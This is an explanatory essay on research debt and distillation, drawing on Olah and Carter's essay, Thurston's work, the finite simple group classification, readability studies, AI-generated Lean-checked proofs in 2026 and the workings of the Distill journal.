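# Research debt, distillation and the Distill journal

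## What research debt is and how explanation could reduce it

Research debt is the backlog a field builds up when its members publish results but never explain them well, so that each newcomer has to work them out again. Chris Olah and Shan Carter named the problem in *Research Debt* (2017) and proposed distillation as the remedy. To distill a research result is to explain and rework it until others can understand it with less effort, and a distiller is a researcher whose main role is doing this. In machine learning, "distillation" also refers to an unrelated technique, training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

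Two branches of AI research, AI alignment and mechanistic interpretability, play a large part in what came of the idea. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the computations inside a trained neural network. It looks for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's head, and for circuits, which are connected sets of features that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers in both fields rely heavily on self-publication, putting their work on a website or preprint server without a journal's decision.

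### The debt and its forms

Olah and Carter compare getting to the frontier of a subject to climbing a mountain. Whoever reaches the top adds a few stones, so the next person has further to climb. Mathematicians have done this for centuries, and their subject now has more peaks than anyone could climb in a lifetime. Olah and Carter argue that outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks could put staircases into the mountain, and that the climb is therefore debt, although people tend to take its length as a sign of how much the field has achieved.

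Taken literally, that claim is too strong, since even a perfectly explained theorem takes some time to learn. Lucy Keer's sympathetic reply, *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), is more moderate. She thinks one person will probably never again be able to range over all of mathematics, but that a lot of compression is still possible.

The "debt" in "research debt" comes from programming. According to the website *history of tech debt*, Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992 in a short report about a portfolio management system, presented at a conference in Vancouver. A team that ships the first version of its code before it quite understands the problem has in effect taken out a loan. The loan speeds up the work and does little harm if the team soon rewrites the code. Otherwise, the time programmers later lose to the awkward code is the interest.

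The technical debt analogy fits research fairly well. A paper with a rough new idea is like the first version of the code, the extra effort of each later reader is like the interest, and distillation is like the rewrite. Olah and Carter accept that young ideas naturally go through a rough stage, as prototypes do in engineering, but they object when researchers put the rough version into a paper and move on. The analogy is looser in one respect, because a software company that skips the rewrite mostly makes extra work for itself, whereas a researcher who skips the explanation makes extra work for each reader.

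Olah and Carter list four forms of the debt: poor exposition, undigested ideas, bad abstractions and notation, and noise. By poor exposition they mean that an important idea has no good explanation, so readers struggle to understand it. The transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, is an example. Five years after its invention, Phuong and Hutter (2022) wrote in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that they knew of no published pseudocode (a short, exact description of an algorithm for human readers) for any version of it. Some papers of more than 100 pages described their model in only a few lines of informal prose. Anyone who wanted the exact procedure had to work it out from program code, which often ran to thousands of lines. Phuong and Hutter's essentially complete description takes about 50 lines.

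They also mention a great blog post on transformers and grant that practitioners may have had all the detail they needed. Theorists did not, because they need an exact statement of an algorithm before they can prove anything about it. Whether an exposition is poor therefore depends a good deal on the reader.

New gaps also keep appearing. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) cover a newer speciality, writing algorithms directly into a transformer's parameters instead of training it. They found that the subject was hard to learn, especially because the key results were scattered across many papers, and they gathered those results into a set of recipes.

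Undigested ideas can be a subtler problem. An idea is undigested when nobody has found the analogies and language that would make it easy to understand, even if correct and complete accounts are in print. For example, in 1963 the mathematician Paul Cohen invented a technique called forcing and used it to show that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, cannot prove the continuum hypothesis, which says that no size of infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. In *A beginner's guide to forcing*, Chow (2007) wrote that forcing was still totally mysterious to the vast majority of mathematicians, including some who knew a little logic. Numerous textbooks gave full proofs, but readers could check the theorems and even learn to use them while still feeling that only a genius could have discovered them. Chow proposed the term "open exposition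 problem", modeled on "open research problem", for a subject that nobody has yet explained in a way that gives every step a clear motive and makes students feel they could have arrived at it themselves.

Olah and Carter give two examples of bad abstractions and notation: an object with extra electrons is negative, and pi is wrong. Physicists chose which charge to call positive before anyone had discovered the electron, and as a result the electrons in a wire move in the opposite direction to the conventional current. Pi is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, although most formulas use the radius. If mathematicians had chosen the ratio of circumference to radius (twice pi, which advocates of the change call "tau"), a quarter turn would be a quarter of the constant instead of half of it. People can still do physics and geometry with these conventions, but every student has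 to remember an extra minus sign or factor of two. Since every existing textbook uses the old conventions, removing this kind of research debt may take more effort than living with it.

Noise is the excess of papers, with no easy way to filter or summarize them. Around the time of the essay, *DLPaper2Code* (2017), a paper on generating code automatically from deep-learning articles, reported about 35,800 deep-learning papers since 2016. The figure comes from a Google Scholar search for the phrase "deep learning", so it probably includes many papers that only mention the subject, but no one could have read more than a small fraction of them. Only 101 of the 567 papers at NIPS 2016, a leading machine-learning conference, came with their code, and re-implementing a paper took at least a few days. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) adds that this fast-moving field had no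 authoritative sources.

Olah and Carter think experts experience research debt mainly as noise, and they attribute part of that noise to poor exposition. Readers often want one sentence that gives a paper's point, but have to struggle through the paper to find it. Authors find it easiest to reach the few people who would care about their work by trying to get everyone's attention, and the profession rewards them for publishing a lot.

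### The arithmetic of interpretive labor

The argument rests on the idea of interpretive labor, the effort needed to get an idea from one mind to another, which the explainer and the reader share. The anthropologist David Graeber, in *Dead zones of the imagination*, used the phrase for the work that falls on the powerless, who have to understand the powerful far more than the powerful have to understand them. Olah and Carter, who cite a later book by Graeber, keep the idea that the work can be unevenly divided but leave out its connection to power. An explainer can work hard so that the audience understands almost without effort, or do the minimum and leave the audience to struggle.

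With a lecture, a book or a web page, one person explains and many people try to understand. Let explaining cost *a* hours, once, and let understanding cost *b* hours for each of *N* readers. The total is then

*a* + *bN*.

Suppose an author spends 10 hours writing up a result and each of 200 readers needs 5 hours to understand it. The total is 10 + 5 × 200 = 1,010 hours. Now suppose the author spends another 100 hours on the explanation, and this saves each reader one hour. The total falls to 110 + 4 × 200 = 910 hours. The break-even point is 100 readers, because the extra 100 hours of writing buy back one hour per reader. (The figures are invented, to show how the sum behaves.)

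| Readers | Rough version: 10 + 5*N* | Careful version: 110 + 4*N* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 260 hours | 310 hours |
| 100 | 510 hours | 510 hours |
| 200 | 1,010 hours | 910 hours |
| 1,000 | 5,010 hours | 4,110 hours |

With 200 readers, the careful version saves readers 200 hours in total and takes the author 100 extra hours to write, so the community gains 100 hours. An author who considers only his or her own time will never write it, however many readers there are.

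The same expression describes a research community in which everyone tries to understand everyone else. Each member spends *a* hours writing up their own ideas once and *b* hours understanding each colleague's. As the group grows, the time each member spends explaining stays the same, but the time spent understanding rises. If members can spend 1,000 hours a year on both, each can keep up with 198 colleagues using the rough papers of the example, or 222 if everyone switches to careful papers. The gain is modest because everyone also has to spend an extra 100 hours writing.

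Past that size, people stop trying to follow everyone and narrow their interests. Olah and Carter conclude that this is why growing fields split into specialities. Researchers specialize to limit the effort of understanding others' work, and the size a field can sustain depends on how its members divide their effort between explaining and understanding. They argue that as research debt accumulates, researchers find it harder to build on each other's work and the field fragments. They cite the mathematician William Thurston's account of accidentally killing a field in this way.

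Bad explanation can't be the whole reason for specialities. Even a superb paper takes some time to read, so *b* never falls to zero and a large enough field will split anyway. Few researchers need to understand all of their colleagues' work, either. On this model, better explanation can delay the split and make it easier for researchers to read work from other specialities afterwards.

Polishing an explanation saves time overall only if enough people read it. In a field with tens of thousands of papers, most will never find 100 people who want to work through them, and 100 hours of polishing would then take more time than it saved. Authors also cannot easily tell, at the time of writing, which results will last. Someone who waits a few years can pick out the ideas that everybody turned out to need, but the early readers will already have struggled.

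The result also has to be worth learning. A clear explanation of a wrong or unproductive result may do harm by attracting more readers. If 1,000 people each spend 4 hours on it, they lose 4,000 hours in total, compared with 1,000 hours if 200 people each spend 5.

Finally, saving time only matters if readers can use the time saved. Olah and Carter note that Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save humanity 30 hours (nearer 28, for exactly 100,000 readers). But nobody does anything with a spare second, even if the total is large. An hour saved for each reader is useful, provided they understand as much as they would have from the slower explanation. The formula also assumes that every reader puts in the full effort *b*, when in practice many people who meet a bad explanation give up. They lose only a little time, but the field loses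 whatever they would have done with the idea, so the formula may well understate the harm done by bad explanation.

### Distillation and the people who might do it

Olah and Carter say that good explanations often transform an idea, so distillation is more than a final polish that a good editor could apply. Refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. They see explaining and thinking as nearly the same activity, and believe that when researchers fail to explain an idea well, it is frequently a sign that they could understand it better. Some people have a much more developed version of an idea than anyone has made public, because journals often have no place for it. Research debt includes these unpublished versions.

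Chow's guide to forcing is an example of such a transformation. It leaves out most of the proofs and instead compares forcing to a construction in algebra. Algebraists routinely adjoin a new element *X* to a system of numbers *R* to get a larger system *R*[*X*]. Cohen similarly started with a structure *M* that satisfies the axioms of set theory and adjoined a new object *U*, building *U* one step at a time so that he could control what would be true in the enlarged structure *M*[*U*]. This let him make the continuum hypothesis false in *M*[*U*] while keeping the axioms true. A reader who understands this comparison knows what the technical proofs are for. Chow said that the guide did not solve the open exposition problem, and hoped that others would continue the work.

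Weaver's short book *Forcing for Mathematicians* (2014) seems to have made forcing clear to at least one reader. *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2022) recounts how its author studied forcing alone, first from chapters in an advanced textbook and then from Weaver's book. Reading Weaver a couple of times "made everything clear". The paper credits part of this clarity to Weaver's choice of mathematical apparatus, such as using partially ordered sets where others use Boolean algebras. Copy-editing could not have made that change to the argument, so the example supports Olah and Carter's claim. However, this reader had already been through the harder book, and some of the clarity may have come from studying the subject a second time.

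Phuong and Hutter's work on transformers also suggests that explaining a program can reveal things its programmers did not know. They write that turning a program into pseudocode requires removing boilerplate and some of the optimizations, and replacing code with mathematics wherever possible, such as loops with sums. This can expose mistakes in the program, as it did for an earlier paper that condensed an implementation of more than 1,000 lines into 25 lines of pseudocode.

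Olah and Carter argue against leaving distillation to a single textbook author, because no one person has the energy to rework every idea in a field from scratch. They also reject handing it to people who write well but lack expertise, because refining an idea takes creativity and deep understanding, just as novel research does.

Keer sets a lower standard for explanations than Olah and Carter do. She writes that excellent explainers are probably rare, but that existing explanations are very easy to improve on, and that anyone with half-decent notes on a badly explained topic can help by polishing them and putting them online. The arithmetic partly supports her. Ten hours spent on notes that save 50 readers an hour each leave the community 40 hours better off, whereas 100 hours spent on a beautiful essay that saves each of them two hours produce no net saving. Olah and Carter's standard makes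 more sense for ideas like forcing, where decent notes had existed for decades and hadn't helped most people. Keer also thinks that going back and forth over known material is itself a route to original research. People in AI alignment later disagreed about whether distillation is separate from research at all.

Few researchers distil, and one cynical explanation is that they like their work to look difficult, or want to hide that it is dull or irreproducible, or want to keep competitors from catching up. Olah and Carter accept that such motives exist but don't think they are the main factor. In their experience, most good researchers find that distilling isn't worth the time it takes away from getting new results. Plenty of people would like to do it, they say, but lack a career path, places to learn, and role models, because colleagues don't count the work as a real research contribution.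 Keer, who left academia after her thesis thinking that she loved physics and was bad at research, recognized herself in this. She adds that such people tend to disappear quickly when the only reward is for getting to the top first.

Olah and Carter offer all of this as testimony, without a survey, and they allow that other fields may differ or that they may not be cynical enough. The cost formula does support their explanation, since an author who puts in effort *a* and gets nothing back has reason to stop early even without bad motives. If the main obstacle is that explaining goes unrewarded, a field can try rewarding it, whereas credit for clear writing would change little if the main obstacle were vanity or secrecy. The essay launched alongside the journal Distill, a $10,000 prize for outstanding explanations of machine learning, and software tools for making interactive web articles,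 whose diagrams readers can change to see what follows. Olah and Carter called this just a start. They said distillers would also need places to learn the craft and reliable jobs, and hoped these would come with time.

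## Does poor explanation slow a field? Mathematics and measured evidence

Olah and Carter take their example of a field that research debt killed from *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by the leading geometer William Thurston. The essay describes his work in two subjects. He proved theorems quickly in the first but explained little, while in the second he put much of his effort into explaining, and the subject grew.

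### Thurston's two subjects

As a graduate student, Thurston took up foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, like the sheets in a stack of paper. He soon proved several major theorems, including one that determines which spaces have a foliation. He published the most important results, but he proved theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, mathematicians began to leave the field. They told each other that Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and fairly soon Thurston moved on as well.

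He thinks plenty of approachable questions remained, and he gives two other explanations. First, his papers relied on background that was not standard in such a young field, and they included cryptic remarks, for instance that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He believes this discouraged many students and mathematicians, who found the key proofs hard to learn. Second, he had assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves. They also needed theorems of their own, because mathematicians build careers on credit for theorems.

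Research debt includes hard papers but not a shortage of theorems left to claim, so students might still have stayed away if Thurston had written clearly at the same pace. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) notes that in the introduction to the 1976 paper that supposedly killed the field, Thurston asked for further work, especially with the geometrical methods of his predecessors, because his own method made the foliations hard to picture. He saw part of the problem at the time, but saying so did not keep people in the field. The mathematician G. Meigniez has since returned to Thurston's ideas and shown that a 1965 theorem about foliations in three dimensions does not generalize to higher dimensions, which fits Thurston's view that there was more to find.

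Thurston handled his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, differently. He conjectured that all such spaces have a certain kind of geometric structure and proved this for a large class of them. Most topologists knew little of the hyperbolic geometry he used. He wrote notes for a graduate course that tried to convey how he actually thought, and every couple of months he sent them to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. He also gave many talks. At a workshop in 1980, he found that some parts of the proof took two minutes to explain to topologists but an hour to explain to analysts, and that the reverse was true for other parts. He published definitions and ways of thinking but was slow to publish proofs of all the theorems he could prove, which left other people room to find their own proofs and get credit for them.

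By the time Thurston wrote the essay, quite a number of mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject, and research was thriving. This is decent evidence that a good explainer can help a field grow. However, Thurston both explained more and left more credit for others, and his account doesn't show how much each change contributed. The two subjects may also have differed in what they offered newcomers.

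The notes were also slow to read. Readers wrote that the notes were inspiring and beautiful, but that a seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section. Few people worked through the harder sections until much later. But readers were learning a way of thinking that they could apply to other problems. The formula counts only hours of effort per reader, so it leaves out this benefit and would rate the notes poorly.

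Thurston also describes how the time needed to communicate a proof depends on the medium. Within a speciality, one person can often explain a significant new proof to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a talk, and a few hours or perhaps days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. In conversation, people draw, gesture and ask about whatever they missed, whereas authors translate their ideas into symbols and readers have to translate them back. Outsiders find translating them back much harder because they don't recognize the idea behind a standard string of formulas.

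Thurston's essay responded to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*. They agreed that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but warned that someone of his extraordinary power should be careful about inferring what others need from his own experience. They also took him to want less emphasis on rigor, although he had explicitly denied wanting a weaker standard of proof. Their warning has some merit, since Thurston probably needed less written detail than most people, but his readers were the ones asking for more explanation.

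### The enormous theorem

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, which break down no further. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), a post by a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, puts the proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people put it closer to 10,000 pages.

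According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, no human had fully understood the whole proof of the classification. Most mathematicians therefore have to trust the specialists. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker use the history of the classification to study the role of trust and consensus in mathematics. That trust can be premature. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one case still had a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not close until 2004.

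A small group has been rewriting the proof for decades. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon (1994) began publishing a reorganized and simplified version in *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, and the series reached its fourth volume by 1999. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, reported that the team was still partway through. Ten volumes are now out. The latest, *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10*, by Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, is 570 pages long, and its title ends with "Case A", so there is more to come. Daniel Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume appeared, and Richard Lyons was born in 1945. Lyons and Ronald Solomon also wrote a 350-page overview of the proof with two other people, and this overlap suggests that few people can do this work.

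The usual estimate for the finished rewrite is around 5,000 pages, about a third of the original. If that is right, reorganizing the proof can make it much shorter, but it will still be longer than almost anyone will read. The original was long partly because about 100 people wrote it in pieces without knowing how the whole would fit together, and partly because the theorem is hard. Only the length due to the first cause is research debt that a distiller could remove.

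It's also not clear that the unread proof has slowed many people down. Mathematicians can use the list of simple groups without reading the proof. Thurston makes the same point about his own geometrization theorem, which colleagues quickly began to quote, relying on expert opinion and the available documentation. The difficulty is for anyone who wants to check the classification or reuse its methods, and it grows as the people who know the proof retire and die.

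### What researchers have measured

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones reasoned that if each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, people will start later, specialize more narrowly and rely more on teams. He tested this on United States patents from 1975 to 1999, with age data for more than 50,000 inventors. The age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade. Inventors also became less likely to change technical fields between patents. Jones then compared fields, using the tree of earlier patents behind each patent as a measure of how much there was to know. Inventors in fields with larger trees were more specialized and worked in larger teams.

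These findings fit Olah and Carter's picture, in which the climb gets longer and fields split up as a result. But a growing number of inventions would produce the same findings even if every one had an excellent explanation. A tree of earlier patents measures the volume of knowledge, not the quality of the writing, so if the comparison between fields supports either explanation, it supports volume. Other changes could also produce the trends. Longer doctorates delay a first patent even if the extra years teach little, and cheaper communication makes large teams easier to run.

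In *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (2017), Pontus Plavén-Sigray and three colleagues applied two standard readability formulas to 709,577 abstracts published in 123 journals between 1881 and 2015. One formula, the Flesch Reading Ease score, gives lower scores to text with longer sentences and more syllables per word. The other uses sentence length and the share of words missing from a list of common ones. Readability fell steadily on both measures. The share of abstracts with a Flesch score below zero, which indicates text that is hard even for college graduates, rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in 2015.

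The formulas don't distinguish a clear technical sentence from a muddled one of the same length. A new technical term counts against an abstract even if it saves the reader effort. One of Thurston's examples is "group", which replaced a roundabout phrase about systems of substitutions and made the idea much easier to communicate. So part of the decline may come from the growing volume of knowledge, which leaves more things to name. But Plavén-Sigray and his colleagues also found more general scientific jargon, words like "robust" and "underlying" that aren't specific to any subject, and growing knowledge is a poor explanation for those. They didn't test readers, so they could not show that anyone understood less or took longer to read.

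To separate explanation from volume, a researcher has to change the writing and keep the content fixed. For *Writing matters* (2024), Jan Feld, Corinna Lines and Libby Ross did this by having language editors improve the writing in papers by economics PhD students. Thirty economists each judged five original papers and five edited ones, and none saw both versions of the same paper. The economists rated the edited papers about 0.2 standard deviations higher in overall quality and were about 8 percentage points more likely to say that they would accept them for a conference.

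This is the best-designed of the three studies, but it tests the claim about newcomers only indirectly. The judges were experts, and they rated papers without having to learn from them or build on them. Language editing also changes much less than distillation, which may replace the whole argument. The study is more relevant to rewards. Better wording brought authors some benefit, at least with the people who decide what gets accepted, whereas Olah and Carter say that good researchers find distilling isn't worth their time. A direct test would give newcomers either a rough or a distilled account of the same result, then measure how long they took to understand it and what they could do with it afterwards.

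### Proofs that computers can check and people can't follow

In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs that experts accepted as correct but could hardly read. On September 8 OpenAI published a 166-page solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The solution came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The Lean version passed the check, and mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the result. But James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or show how the ideas connect, though he thought it could help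 the field after serious rewriting.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but a reader who struggles through the 166 pages can't assume that the computer has checked each step.

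On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts covered 372 families of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. At the time, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day and revised 14 others. Only ten families came with summaries of the model's reasoning, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

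Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to the solutions. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, found that the write-ups varied wildly in quality and expected that checking and digesting them would take months. Nicholas Williams wrote that the release contained many new facts, but that human understanding must always be the end goal. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin.

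Some later proofs are too long for anyone to read in full. On November 10 a committee of five physicists endorsed OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, is consistent and exact. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Ten days later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he supplied roughly 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional proof. The organization that develops Lean ran its checker and declared full confidence in the result.

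The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's program but found it very complicated. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the program stalled because too few people could continue it. Better exposition might have enabled more people to continue it, or the work may just have been too hard.

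In October, Axiom similarly formalized the classification of the finite simple groups. Dozens of AI agents took 24 days to turn the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean, nearly 2,900 for every page of the original. The agents followed the original proof, not the unfinished rewrite. Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describe how they got around a flawed argument for one major step. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied. Gorenstein's successors no longer need to worry that the theorem will turn out to be false after the last specialist dies. Their rewrite is still useful because people won't learn group theory from 43 million lines of code.

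The most immediate benefit of a checked proof is that people can rely on the theorem, but even an unchecked proof can be convenient. OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, spared the number theorist Dongryul Kim some technical difficulties in his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian report of a *Financial Times* article. The proof was still awaiting verification, and Kim doubted that anyone understood it. In the same report, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said that mathematicians need to know both that a result is true and why, because their job is to build and understand structures.

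Some readers have already got ideas from the proofs. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that he found the solutions deeply creative and had recognized a favorite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. In May, OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and it says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof has inspired further work. A Ukrainian report from December, Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, says that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and other outside readers noticed that an OpenAI proof also settled a harder problem about the limits of computation, which was not the main task the model had been given. These readers are experts who knew what to look for, so their success is weak evidence that a newcomer could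 learn from the same papers.

OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, and plans to fund workshops on understanding major results. Citations matter because they show readers where to learn the background. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of OpenAI's most exciting earlier results used recent ideas from the literature without citing them properly.

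Better papers would not solve the problem of credit. Henry Bradford, also writing for Proofs and Prompts, worried that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University suggested that the October release had wiped out the entire research programs of some early-career mathematicians, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Thurston described a similar combination in foliations, where important theorems arrived quickly in papers that were hard to learn from, and fewer were left for anyone else to prove. Mathematicians started to leave foliations within a couple of years of Thurston's theorems, so reactions from the first two months are too early to show whether students will now avoid the subjects on OpenAI's list.

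## The Distill journal, 2017 to 2021: how it worked

Olah and Carter thought researchers rarely explain results well because explaining earns them no credit, so on March 20, 2017, they launched Distill, a machine learning journal that would publish explanations as research. Its articles were free web pages, often with interactive diagrams.

### The launch and the backers

Both founders worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Carter was a software engineer and Olah was a research scientist. Carter and Olah (2017) called the journal an independent organization in *Distill*, a post on Google's research blog, and named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as collaborators. YC Research was the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

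Each of these three partners had someone on the steering committee. Michael Nielsen, a research fellow at Y Combinator, announced the journal on the company's behalf (Nielsen, 2017, *Distill*). OpenAI also announced it and said that Andrej Karpathy would join the committee (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017, *Distill*). Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind was also a member (Mohamed and King, 2017, *Distill*). Other members came from data visualization, including Mike Bostock, who created a widely used tool for drawing interactive charts in a browser, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the *New York Times* (Packt Hub, *Momentum works*).

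The only money OpenAI and DeepMind mentioned in their announcements was for a prize for clear explanation. The editors were unpaid and ran the journal on top of their research jobs. They had been publishing informally since September 2016 and had four articles online by the end of that year.

### Why they chose a journal

People had read the articles on Olah's blog more than two million times, and some university courses used them. On the day Distill launched, he explained in a blog post, colah (2017), why he would stop writing most of his deep-learning articles for the blog. He had come to feel that explaining other people's discoveries was secondary in a research field, and that his work was somehow illegitimate. He wrote that good jobs existed for excellent distillers, but that outsiders couldn't see how to get one. He hoped that a journal would make explanation count as a real academic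 contribution.

This rests on the idea that academics get credit mainly for publications in recognized venues. Machine learning had plenty of journals and conferences, but Carter and Olah wrote that none was dedicated to explanations and visualizations, and that the traditional ones couldn't display interactive diagrams. Someone who built a superb diagram often got credit for it only by writing a conventional paper around it. On the journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the editors called these "proxy papers" and complained that they multiply effort and divide attention. If a peer-reviewed journal published the diagram itself, the person who made it could list it as a publication and would have a career reason to make another.

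The editors therefore gave Distill the usual features of a journal. It had an ISSN, the number that identifies a periodical, and its articles had DOIs, permanent identifiers that other papers can cite. Nielsen wrote that the articles would also appear in Google Scholar, which would help authors get academic credit.

Getting an ISSN was the easy part of the plan, since thousands of periodicals have one. An ISSN lets a hiring committee count an article, but the committee still decides how much it is worth. The editors concluded in 2021 that publishing in Distill had made little difference to most institutions.

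Olah also wanted a journal so that collaborators could share credit. The owner of a personal blog gets most of the credit for an article published there, and company blogs exclude outside collaborators. Distill listed authors and their affiliations at the top, as a conventional paper does, so people from several institutions could publish together without one of them seeming to own the result.

### From first draft to published correction

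Distill's editors warned in their instructions for authors that writing and illustrating an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours. They suggested that at least one author should be very enthusiastic about explaining things well. Most articles on Olah's own blog had taken him between 50 and 200 hours.

In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Sam Greydanus (2020) describes what it was like to write a Distill article with Olah about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He reread a textbook, watched a lecture series, spent a lot of time at a whiteboard, and deleted everything and started again a couple of times. For a conference paper he imagines explaining his results to one of his professors, but for Distill he imagined a smart undergraduate. He advises authors to allow about twice as long as for a conference paper, for both writing and review.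 He sometimes found the process frustrating and painful, but he recommends it and thinks it made him a better researcher. He says the editors spent a lot of time teaching him, though he may have had more help than most authors because Olah was a founding editor.

The editors accepted new research, explanations of existing research, and occasionally commentary, datasets or tools. They set no word limit but warned that it was easy to ramble.

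The author built the article as a web page with Distill's software and stored the files in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code and a record of every change. The repository could stay private at first. Distill's system automatically turned each new draft into a password-protected web page that the author could show to colleagues for comments. To submit, the author gave the reviewers access to the repository and emailed the editors. Until they changed the rules in 2018, the editors spent many hours helping authors improve their submissions. After that, they considered only complete articles and judged them as submitted.

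An editor first took about one to four weeks to decide whether the article looked like a fit for the journal. If it did, the editor usually brought in outside reviewers, chosen for the perspectives the article needed, and peer review took roughly another one to three months. These times varied greatly with how quickly the authors responded.

Reviewers judged an article on three criteria:

- **Advancing dialogue.** The article had to move the research community's discussion forward significantly. New results could do this, but so could a new perspective on known results or a commentary on public policy.
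- **Outstanding communication.** This often meant interactive diagrams, but the editors didn't require them.
- **Scientific integrity.** The results had to be accurate, the general description of the work had to match them, and the authors had to be open about weaknesses.

Distill gave its reviewers a worksheet for applying these criteria. Reviewers first identified the type of contribution an article made, which could be a better explanation or a new tool for thinking as well as a novel finding. They then rated its significance from 1 to 5 relative to its length, so a short article with a narrow but valuable point could still do well. The second criterion, the quality of the writing, was unusual. A conference may accept a badly written paper because its results are good, but Distill's editors said they had to turn away good articles that other venues might publish.

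Reviewers posted their comments as GitHub "issues", the discussion threads that programmers use to report bugs. When the editors published an article, they made its repository public and moved it to Distill's own account. Anyone could then read the reviews and trace how the article had developed. If the editors rejected an article, the author decided whether to share the reviews, so outsiders could not easily study why the journal rejected work.

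Review continued after publication. Readers could open new issues about an article, and Distill's moderators oversaw the discussion. If an author did not address a significant problem, the editors could display it in the article's margin. By August 2018, according to Distill (2018), readers had submitted typo corrections and more thorough edits, and some had started discussions with authors.

Editors could not handle a paper that they had written or could not judge objectively. Their fellow editors instead appointed an acting editor, a researcher from the relevant field with no close ties to the authors, and named that person in the public review log. The editors had previously found substitutes through the steering committee, with help from Ian Goodfellow, a machine-learning researcher on the committee. But conflicts came up so often in such a small community that the editors wanted a procedure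 that didn't involve the committee each time.

Distill also refused articles that were substantially the same as something formally published elsewhere, and it was cautious about work that had appeared informally. This rule against dual submission came directly from the theory of credit. If Distill had published friendly companions to ordinary papers, hiring committees could have kept counting the papers and treated the Distill articles as accompanying blog posts. But the rule also made Distill riskier for authors, because someone who spent 100 hours on an article could not also publish essentially the same work at a conference and had to rely on the reputation of a new journal.

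### Output and readers

The number of articles Distill published depends on how one counts its two "threads", collections of short articles and comments that grew over time. One thread was about circuits in an image-recognition network and the other about self-organizing systems. Distill's own list counts each thread as one item and comes to 30 articles, leaving out two editorials. ML Anthology, an online catalog of machine-learning papers with yearly pages from *Distill 2016* through 2021, lists each thread's introduction and articles separately.

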